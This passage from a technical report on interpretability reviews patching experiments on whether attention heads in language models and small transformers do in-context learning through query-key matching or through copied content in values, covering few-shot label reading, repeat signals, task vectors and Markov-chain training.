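Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the keys. After patching the queries, they swapped the keys of the item that fitted the new rule and an item that fitted neither the new rule nor the original one. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of 552 cases. Because the swap left the values in place, the keys determined which item the heads read, and the answer came from that item's value.

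When the researchers instead patched the queries of 79 function-vector heads, the model followed the new rule in only 0.2% of cases. But the test replaced those heads' queries, not their outputs, so they could still supply information that the filter heads use in their own queries.

The filter heads matter less when the model has to do something other than select an item. Allowing them to read only the first token cut accuracy on object selection from 100% to 22.5%, while the same restriction on random heads left it at 99.6%. With the filter heads restricted, accuracy fell only to 89.8% on counting the matching items and stayed at 98.6% on checking whether any item matched.

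The order of the prompt matters even more. When the question came before the list, patching the queries had almost no effect. With this order, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result at that item's position. To test this, the researchers replaced each item's representation with one from a run with a different question, so that only one item, a wrong one, was marked as a match. When they also patched in another question at an early or middle layer, the model picked the marked item. Because they replaced whole representations, the later heads could have used the mark in either the keys or the values.

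In a few-shot prompt, the test input comes last, so a demonstration's representation cannot encode whether the demonstration resembles the test input. Contextualization can still add information about whether the demonstration is clear or ambiguous.

### Two heads that supply the test input's class

Gao and Gao had found that in few-shot prompts with invented labels, the keys at the label tokens carry each demonstration's class. To examine the queries, they replaced the test input with a sentence of the other class and looked for activations at the answer position that carried the effect of this change. They identified two heads in Qwen3-4B, in layers 22 and 23. To learn which later components use these heads' output, they patched it in while holding those components at their original values.

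| Patched from the prompt with the other test input | Held at original values | Change in margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | – | −1.33 |
| All attention outputs, layers 21–29 | – | −1.10 |
| Outputs of the two heads | – | −0.53 |
| Outputs of the two heads | Queries, layers 24–29 | −0.14 |
| Outputs of the two heads | Queries, layers 24–35 | −0.04 |
| Outputs of the two heads | Late MLPs | −0.66 |

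The two heads carry 40% of the effect of changing the test input, whereas random pairs of heads from the same layers carry less than 0.05 nats. Holding the later queries fixed removes 93% of the pair's effect. The effect grows when the late MLPs are held fixed, so those MLPs normally reduce it.

The 93% applies only to the pair's share. The effect traced from these two heads into later queries is about 0.49 of the total 1.33 nats, or 37%. It is also unclear what the researchers held fixed, because their text refers to "queries" but one figure caption refers to "attention outputs". Holding the outputs fixed would also block anything that later heads copy from the answer position itself. The result is therefore better evidence that later heads use the pair's output than that they use it only in their queries.

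The direction that the two heads write is nearly perpendicular to the direction that encodes the class at the label tokens (cosine 0.07). The query and key can still match, because a head applies different matrices to the two positions. For example, suppose the label tokens store the class in the first coordinate of the residual stream and the answer position stores it in the second. If $W_K$ reads the first coordinate and $W_Q$ reads the second, the query and key match even though the two directions are perpendicular.

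A better test is whether the pair's output points in directions that affect the readers' scores. If $\Delta k$ is the average difference between a reader's keys for the two classes, and $h$ is the residual stream at the answer position, the reader's preference for one class over the other is proportional to

$$(W_Q h)\cdot \Delta k = h \cdot (W_Q^{\top}\Delta k)$$

so the direction that matters to that reader is $W_Q^{\top}\Delta k$. Gao and Gao collected these directions for the readers in layers 24 to 29. Together they account for 64% of the pair's output, measured by squared length, while random sets of directions of the same number account for 4%.

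The pair belongs to a group of heads that read the words of the test input, so the input's class first reaches the answer position as copied content. In Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B, many more heads share this step, and in SmolLM3 no pair carries as much as 40%.

### A signal that some label has repeated

The readers' queries also contain the signal for repeated labels, which helps the readers attend to the labels at all. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found this signal as a single direction in the residual stream at the answer position. Prompts with repeated labels scored about +18 along this direction, while otherwise identical prompts with no repeated labels scored about −21.

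Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeats by attending from each label to earlier copies of it. Ablating them lowered the score on prompts with repeated labels from +18.3 to −0.3, so something else must supply roughly half of the difference. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then attend evenly to the label tokens and bring the signal to the answer position. Patching these heads' values carried 93–100% of the signal, compared with 3–10% for their keys, so this step relies almost entirely on the content route.

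The same signal changes the attention weights in the readers. When the researchers added it to prompts without repeats, the attention sink's score fell relative to a matching label's by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in three strong readers. This multiplies the ratio of attention on the matching label to attention on the sink by about 6 to 38. The preference for matching over non-matching labels rose much less, by 0.34 to 0.48 nats, or a factor of about 1.5.

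The signal therefore mostly determines the total attention the labels receive. It also doesn't identify the task, because swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt reverses the rule but leaves the repeats unchanged.

To measure how much of the effect passes through the readers' queries, Gao and Gao ablated the sixteen detectors, added the signal by hand, and then removed it from the queries of twenty readers only. On prompts without repeats, adding the signal raised the margin by 0.58 nats, and removing it from those queries reduced the gain to 0.43. With twice as much of the signal, the gain fell from 0.90 to 0.61. Adding the signal had lowered one reader's attention to the sink from 0.91 to 0.37, and removing it from the queries raised that attention to 0.51.

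So these queries account for a quarter to a third of the gain in this experiment, and for about half in another run. Removing the signal from every head's queries in layers 23 to 35 reduced the gain no more than removing it from the twenty readers' queries, and removing it from the MLPs' inputs had no specific effect. How the signal produces the rest of the gain is unknown. The share that passes through the readers' queries varies between models, from 12–46% in SmolLM3 to 37–79% in Llama.

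### Which part of the prompt determines the query

The query contains information about the class of the test input and the repetition of labels. Wang and colleagues compared the influence of the demonstrations and the test input more directly. They kept a prompt's keys and values but took the query at the answer position from a corrupted copy of the prompt. They made the copy either by replacing all the demonstrations with ones from an unrelated task or by replacing only the test input.

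On most of the ambiguous tasks, corrupting the demonstrations shifted the function-vector heads' attention from the clear demonstrations to the ambiguous ones, while corrupting the test input usually reduced their attention to the demonstrations overall. Corrupting the demonstrations also lowered the accuracy of the resulting function vectors much more than corrupting the test input did.

In these tasks, then, the query contains information from the demonstrations about which of them to attend to. Earlier heads must have copied that information to the answer position, so some of the gain attributed to queries and keys in the four-run experiment may depend on copied content.

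In the capitalisation task, corrupting the test input disturbed the preference for clear demonstrations more than corrupting the demonstrations did, and it also reduced accuracy more. This is evidence that the larger effect of corrupting the demonstrations in other tasks is not just noise from changing many more tokens. A likely reason for the capitalisation result is that ambiguous demonstrations such as "Jupiter → Jupiter" start with a capital letter, while clear ones start in lower case. A lower-case test input resembles the clear demonstrations, so a head that attended to similar inputs would also attend to the clear demonstrations.

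Wang and colleagues found no single pattern on ordinary tasks. In some cases, corrupting either part left the function vector about as good as before, so the other part was enough. This agrees with Bakalova and colleagues' finding that queries from other prompts for the same task work nearly as well as the originals. Such queries contain a different test input but come from demonstrations of the same rule.

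In classification with invented labels, the roles are almost reversed. The test input's class determines which labels the readers attend to most, and repetition among the demonstrations affects how much attention the labels get. The difference makes sense because the correct label depends on the test input, while the past-tense task uses the same rule for every verb.

### A name used to look up a code

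He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested how copied content affects attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first answers a question about who owns something by giving a name. A new message then lists names with locker codes and asks for the code of the person just named.

The researchers replaced the early-layer representation of the name with one from another conversation, in which somebody else was the owner and the codes were different. If the model looked up the new name in the current list, it would give a code that was not the right answer in either conversation. The model gave that code in 71 of 128 cases, compared with 12 without the replacement. It gave the correct answer from the other conversation in only 11 cases.

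The patch changed the answer in 72 cases. He and Wu then restored parts of the original computation at the answer position, mainly in layers 20 to 27, where that position attends to the list of codes.

| Change made while the new name stayed in place | Original answer returned |
|---|---|
| Restored the original attention weights | 71 of 72 |
| Restored the original values | 18 of 72 |
| Used random attention weights that differed by as much | 12 of 72 |
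| Restored the original attention weights in layers 5–12 | 0 of 72 |

Putting the changed attention weights into the original run also produced the changed answer in 71 of the 72 cases. In this task, the weights were necessary and sufficient for nearly all the changes in the answer.

That makes the 18 cases for the values look surprisingly high, since this second test also combined changed weights with a run that had the original name. The number may be high because the restored values included those at the answer position, where later layers may already hold the original code.

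The experiment restored attention weights, which depend on both queries and keys, so it doesn't show that the name was in the query. The list of codes comes after the name, and the model could have marked the right entry while reading the list, as the Llama model did when the question came first. Removing the name token's keys and values also lowered ordinary accuracy from 100 to 69 of 128, so the model could often find the owner in some other way.

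### Task vectors that later heads copy

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They used gradient descent to train a task vector, rather than extracting it from demonstrations, so that adding it makes the model answer correctly on prompts without demonstrations. When added at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors gave an average accuracy of 83.5% on seven tasks, compared with 37.3% for function vectors.

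To find out how later heads use such a vector $\theta$, they multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices and added up the results:

$$\theta_{OV} = \sum_h W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\,\theta$$

This sum approximates what the later heads would add to the residual stream if they all copied the vector from the answer position with equal weight. The researchers scaled the sum to the length of $\theta$ and added it to the prompt in place of the original vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored much of the gain in accuracy. A similar sum for the MLPs restored far less, and combining the two sums worked no better than using the one for the heads alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that task vectors act mainly through the heads' output-value circuits.

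The attention patterns fit this conclusion. The heads that mattered most for the trained vector's effect attended less to the first token than random heads did and more to the last few positions, where the vector is. When a head at the answer position attends to that same position, it copies the vector through its values.

But the comparison was with MLPs, and there was no similar comparison for queries. The new vector $\theta_{OV}$ also enters the residual stream at the middle layer, so every later head can use it to compute queries as well as values. Its success shows that the heads' value and output matrices turn the trained vector into something useful, but doesn't rule out that the result then acts through query-key matching. The reconstruction also worked in only five of the eight models, failing in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B.

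A more direct test would add the trained vector but keep all later attention weights as they were without it. If accuracy stayed high, the content route would be sufficient. The reverse test would let the vector change the attention weights but remove its effect on the value vectors.

The tasks also differ in whether the prompt contains the answer. In the list and locker-code tasks it does, and the model has to find it, so it makes sense that the attention weights matter most. The trained vectors were added to prompts such as "I like this movie. Sentiment:", which contain neither the answer nor any demonstrations from which to copy a label, so the vector would have little to match even if it could work as a query. Tasks in which a few-shot prompt supplies a rule but not the answer, such as naming capitals, may need both kinds of step.

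Training can also determine which route a model uses for the same question. He and Wu built small networks in which one module has information about who holds each object and another has information about where each person is. To find the football, the first module can send the holder's name, which the second uses as a query to its own memory. If the first module also has access to the locations, it can send the answer, and the second only needs to pass it on.

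The researchers trained two such networks with the same design, giving the first module both sets of facts. In one network, the second module's facts were random during training, so only the first module could work out the answer. In the other, the second module's facts were reliable. After training, each network answered at least 511 of 512 test questions correctly. They then replaced the first module's messages with messages from another input. Restoring the second module's original queries undid the effect of the new messages in all 512 cases in the network trained with reliable facts, and in none of 511 in the other.

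## What small transformers learn when trained from scratch

He and Wu's networks had two separate modules, so their design partly determined which routes they could learn. Ordinary transformers can also learn either route, depending largely on how varied their training data is. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict sequences. The second head worked by query-key matching after training on many different tasks, but pooled values after training on few.

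### Predicting the next state of a chain

A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ ten-state chains. The researchers drew the chains' transition probabilities at random before training and then kept them fixed. The model had to predict the next state without being told which chain had produced the sequence. The chain corresponds to the task, each pair of neighbouring states to a demonstration, and the current state to the test input.

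Three states and two chains are enough to show the problem. In both chains, B and C each move to one of the other two states with equal probability. From A, chain 1 moves to B 90% of the time and to C 10% of the time, and chain 2 does the reverse. Suppose the model has seen

A B A C A B C A

and must predict what follows the last A.

It could look at what followed A before, which was B, C and B. If a state followed the current one $m$ times out of $n$, and there are $S$ states, the best estimate of its probability for an unknown random chain is

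$$\frac{m+1}{n+S}$$

This gives 0.5 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.17 for A. The method works for any chain, including ones that were not in the training data.

The model could also infer which of the two chains produced the sequence. The three moves from A have probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 under chain 1 and 0.009 under chain 2, so chain 1 is nine times as likely. The probability of B is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This prediction is much more confident, but it requires the model to have memorised the chains. With 128 chains, an ideal predictor that infers the chain nears its best performance after about 100 states, while one that only counts transitions needs about 10,000 to do comparably well.

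### Two circuits in the same architecture

Gibson and colleagues found a circuit for each method. In both circuits, the first-layer head attends to the previous position and copies its state into the current position, so each position holds a pair of neighbouring states.

In the matching circuit, the second head's query holds the current state, and the key at each position holds the state just before that position. In the example, the head attends to the three positions just after an A and copies their states, B, C and B. The average is two-thirds B and one-third C, which the final MLP turns into probabilities. This is an induction head that averages over all its matches, and none of its queries, keys or values needs to identify the chain.

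In the pooling circuit, the first MLP turns each pair of states into an embedding $\lambda$. The second head attends diffusely over the sequence and averages the embeddings, and the second MLP, written $\psi$, combines the average with the current state:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, $\hat\pi_n$ is the predicted distribution over next states, and $\varphi_n$ is a task vector. For the two chains above, one number per pair would be enough: +1 for A followed by B, −1 for A followed by C, and 0 for everything else. The average over the seven pairs is 1/7, and the positive sign indicates chain 1.

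The MLP between the two heads is essential to this circuit because it combines the two states in each pair before the model pools the pairs. Without it, each pair's embedding could only be a sum of one vector for the earlier state and one for the later state. The average of such sums depends on how often each state occurs, but not on which states follow which.

The researchers tested the connections into the second head's queries, keys and values separately. They replaced what a component sends along one connection with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In a model trained on 1,024 chains, the first MLP's output affected predictions through the second head's queries, its keys and the values it copied. In a model trained on 32 chains, the circuit they traced runs from the first MLP through the second head's values to the second MLP. A direct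 connection between the two MLPs supplies the current state.

They then cut all the connections outside each circuit simultaneously, and the predictions stayed reasonably close to the intact model's. But in models that had memorised 64 or 128 chains, the pooling circuit did poorly on its own, and restoring single connections helped only slightly. The simple diagram is therefore most accurate for models trained on few chains.

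A patching test gave more consistent results. The researchers saved the second head's outputs on a sequence from one chain and inserted them into a run on a sequence from another. The model then took the current state from the second sequence but predicted its successor with the first chain's transition probabilities. The same happened in the models with 64 and 128 chains. Patching a whole output usually doesn't separate the effects of query-key matching from those of the values, but here the head's attention is spread widely in both runs, so differences between the chains must reach its output mostly through the values.

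### Why the number of chains matters

Early in training, all the models predict from how often each state occurs. What they learn next depends on $K$, the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, they start to memorise, and above that number they suddenly form the matching circuit. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. With exactly 94 chains and 64 random starting points, some models formed the matching circuit early and others had not formed it after 50,000 training steps.

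Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race. The matching circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while memorising takes longer when there are more of them. To see why an early lead matters, suppose the model's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of two circuits:

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Training increases $\vartheta$ if circuit $a$ predicts better than circuit $b$. The learning signal is proportional to $\vartheta$ for $a$ and to $1-\vartheta$ for $b$, so an early lead for one circuit slows the other's learning. The leading circuit can become dominant even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

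Two experiments support this explanation. Slowing the first head's learning to attend to the previous state by a factor of ten roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the chain's identity, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. The slower learning rate is the cleaner test because it changes neither the model's inputs nor what it can compute, whereas providing the chain's identity removes part of the problem the model would otherwise have to solve.

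Above 94 chains, the matching circuit may be only temporary. Memorising eventually gives a lower training loss, so with enough training the models drift from matching to pooling. The drift takes longer as $K$ increases, and the researchers estimate by extrapolation that it stops happening at about 7,000 chains. A second estimate, based on the share of chains a model memorises, gives about 5,000.

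The upper limit on how many chains the model can handle seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the pooling circuit, removing one of the second MLP's two hidden layers lowered the limit about tenfold, while the depth of the first MLP hardly mattered. Recognising a chain is apparently easier than storing thousands of transition tables and retrieving the right one. The size of the task vector also limits the number of chains.

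A model does not always need matching to handle a new task. Gibson and colleagues also forced the second head to attend equally to every position, which rules out matching there. The model could still learn to predict unfamiliar chains if its residual stream had about 100 dimensions, compared with 64 in the standard model. That gives one dimension for each of the 10 × 10 transition probabilities, so the task vector can carry the whole table and the second MLP only has to look up the right row.

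### A head that cannot select

Some transformers rely on the content route even when there are very few tasks and the answer is uncertain. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 models with 4,051 parameters each. The data consist of groups of three tokens that represent a cause and its two effects, in random order. Each token has a positive and a negative version. If an effect agrees with its cause 80% of the time, one positive effect makes a positive cause four times as likely as a negative one, and two make it sixteen times as likely.

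Each model has two heads, but only one is useful, and its attention weights depend only on position. It can't attend more to a positive token than to a negative one, or more to a cause than to an effect, so any information it passes on about the cause must come from the values. With two tokens, each contributes about 0.54 to 0.57 times what it would alone, so the head roughly averages them.

Averaging discards the amount of evidence. If a positive effect counts as +1, two positive effects average to +1, the same as one. A positive and a negative effect correctly average to 0. After the attention step, the model therefore represents the direction of the evidence but not its strength.

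The final layer normalisation restores most of the difference by rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its output. The part of the stream that identifies the tokens as cause, first effect or second effect consists of three vectors that add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. With two tokens in view, this part is shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the evidence about the cause.

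The correction is less accurate in unfamiliar cases. The models saw three sets of tokens, but for one set, the researchers never trained them to predict the cause after both effects. There, the residual stream shrank only 67% as much as for the other sets, and two agreeing effects did not raise the predicted odds enough. The head's output still works as evidence should. When Mohammadpour and Franke added to it along the direction for a positive cause, the predictions for both the cause and the unseen effect moved roughly as probability theory requires.

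The pooling formula for Markov chains has the same weakness. If every pair in the earlier example occurred twice, the average would still be 1/7, but the odds in favour of chain 1 would rise from 9 to 81. A head that pools evenly therefore can't account for the amount of evidence without another part of the model.

### Familiar and new tasks in one model

A single model can also have separate representations for familiar and new tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, on linear regression and on Markov chains. With three training tasks of each kind, the residual stream in the middle layers was approximately

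$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average over all sequences, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and $\theta_k$ is the task vector for task $k$. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to one and closely follow the probability of each task given the tokens so far. After a few rolls that suit die 1 best, for example, they might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

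To test whether the model uses these weights, the researchers replaced them with random ones and compared its predictions with those the new mixture implies. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

They then trained models on data that was 90% three common tasks, with the rest split among a varying number of rare tasks. The models treated a new task as a mixture of the training tasks when there were few rare tasks. When there were many, the models learned new tasks from the context, and the residual stream for those tasks was nearly perpendicular to the task vectors.

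Removing parts of the residual stream showed that the model needs both the task vectors and the "other directions", which are perpendicular to them. The researchers found these other directions by searching for ones that matter for rare tasks. The table gives the damage from each removal as a share of what the model normally gains from context, so at 100% the context no longer helps.

| Data | Task vectors removed: common tasks | Task vectors removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: common tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
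|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing the same number of random directions did only 2–3% damage. The separation doesn't correspond to the distinction between matching and content. The researchers changed the residual stream, not any head's queries, keys or values. The directions that matter for new tasks encode statistics of the context, such as how often each state follows another, and a model could collect those statistics by matching or by pooling.

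Yan and colleagues also have evidence on why task variety matters. Adding rare tasks normally leaves less data for each one. When they kept the amount of data per task fixed, the shift towards learning from context disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the model from 32 to 512 dimensions only delayed the shift. These results fit the race that sets the lower threshold in Gibson and colleagues' models, since a model memorises a task faster if it sees the task more often. They give less support to a capacity limit, though one could still apply with more tasks than Yan and colleagues tried.

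### A label reader, built and trained

Markov chains have no arbitrary labels, so they don't closely resemble a prompt with labels like "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao came closer to such a prompt by setting the weights of one small transformer by hand and training another from scratch. Besides the writers and readers discussed earlier, the hand-built model contains a version of the repeat signal, which helps readers attend to labels in pretrained models.

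The hand-built model has three layers. The first copies each sentence's class into its label token, copies the test input's class to the answer position, and marks any label that has appeared before. The second averages these marks at the answer position to produce the repeat signal. In the third, the readers' queries contain both the class and the repeat signal, and the attention sink has a fixed key.

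| Labels in the prompt | Change to the model | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None repeats | None | 0.24 |
| None repeats | Signal added | 0.73 |
| Some repeat | None | 0.83 |
| Some repeat | Repeat detector disabled | 0.39 |
| Some repeat | Detector disabled, signal added | 0.84 |
| Some repeat | Detector disabled, signal added everywhere except the readers' queries | 0.39 |

Disabling the detector raised the readers' attention on the sink from 0.02 to 0.54. Removing the signal from the readers' queries eliminated all of the gain from adding it, compared with only part of the gain in Qwen3-4B. The hand-built design is enough to produce the behaviour, but Qwen probably also uses the signal in other ways.

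The trained model has four layers with eight heads each, and 3.4 million parameters. Its vocabulary includes 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes. A "sentence" is three words that share exactly one class. Gao and Gao drew new labels from a set of 32 for every prompt, so the model could not memorise which label goes with which class. It learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 steps, and ended with margins of around 10 nats.

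Two of the parts known from the pretrained models also appeared in the small model. Swapping the residual stream at a label token moved the answer by 7 to 11 nats in every run, so the label tokens hold the information needed for the answer. One or two heads in the last layer read that information. The swap replaced keys and values together, so the small model gives no independent evidence that the class is in the keys and the label is in the values.

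The repeat signal did not appear at first. Gao and Gao had trained three models on a mixture of prompts with and without repeated labels, and three on prompts with repeats only. Reading the labels always gave the right answer in both datasets, so a signal for when to read them would not have helped the models.

For the prompts without repeats, they then drew the answer at random from labels that did not occur in the demonstrations. Copying a label from these prompts was now always wrong, and repetition was the only sign that copying would work. Four of the five models trained this way learned the task, and all four developed a signal. The last column of the table shows how reliably a single direction at the answer position separated the two kinds of prompt, where 0.5 is chance.

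| Training data | Margin, labels repeat | Margin, none repeats | Accuracy of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying always works (six models) | 8.8–10.7 | 8.8–10.7 | 0.45–0.62 |
| Copying fails without repeats (four models) | 8.7–9.1 | 1.8–2.3 | 0.81–1.00 |

The lower margin without repeats follows almost directly from the training data, so changing the signal while keeping the prompt fixed is a better test. In one of the four models, pushing the signal down on a prompt with repeats cut the margin from 9.0 to 1.1, and pushing it up on a prompt without repeats raised the margin from 2.3 to 8.0. Random pushes of the same size on these prompts gave margins of 5.8 and 1.8. In two other models, pushing the signal had a clear effect in only one direction, and in the fourth it had little more effect than a random push in either direction.

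Gao and Gao conclude that the signal forms only when training penalises reading labels that don't repeat. Three kinds of training data are limited evidence for "only", but the explanation is plausible for language models too. Arrows in ordinary text rarely follow a list of demonstrations, so a model that copied an earlier label after every arrow would make many mistakes.

### What carries over to language models

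These models show that one architecture can learn either route, so finding query-key matching in one task is weak evidence of what the same language model does in another. Pretraining text contains rules that recur often, such as past tenses and capital cities, as well as names and codes whose meaning is fixed only within one document. A model could plausibly recognise the familiar rules from pooled values and look up the names and codes by matching, which would fit the earlier results for addition and for invented labels. Testing this would require pretraining language models on text with different numbers of recurring tasks and then patching their keys and values separately.

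The order of events in training offers a looser parallel. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models start out with high induction scores that later fall. Gibson and colleagues' models with an intermediate number of chains also go from matching to pooling. But these models have only one head in their second layer, so any change of method has to show up in that head, whereas Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads and could use both methods at once.

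The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 do not transfer to models trained on natural text, because they come from a particular model trained on random ten-state chains, and natural text has no comparable count of separate tasks. The number of readers doesn't transfer either. One or two heads are enough in Gao and Gao's small model because a single head can shift its output by many nats, far more than any head in Qwen3-4B adds directly. The small models also start with no knowledge of what words mean, and this knowledge strongly affects Qwen's answers when the labels are meaningful.

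Yan and colleagues looked for their two representations in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used tasks such as antonyms and English-French translation, and variants with an unnaturally altered input or answer. As the number of demonstrations grew, the residual stream for the ordinary tasks moved towards the matching task vector, most clearly in the middle layers. For the altered tasks, it stayed nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors. Gemma-3-4B did not follow the usual pattern across layers. The researchers only measured these representations and did not intervene on them.

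Some tasks may have no usable task vector. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues hid a long string of balanced brackets among random tokens. The model's residual stream did not settle into a fixed vector for each string, because predicting the next bracket depends on everything before it. In this report's few-shot tasks, each demonstration is short and shows the whole rule, which is the easiest case for pooling.

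None of the small models tests the mixed account directly. In the example with two chains, the pooling circuit gives uninformative pairs an embedding of 0, so it doesn't need to attend to them less. Those zeros still dilute the average, from 1/3 over the three moves from A to 1/7 over all seven pairs. Attending only to the informative pairs would avoid this, but a later rescaling of the residual stream could also correct it. In the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, the value at "put → put" may point towards the copying rule. Rescaling can't remove that error, so giving the demonstration less weight would work better.
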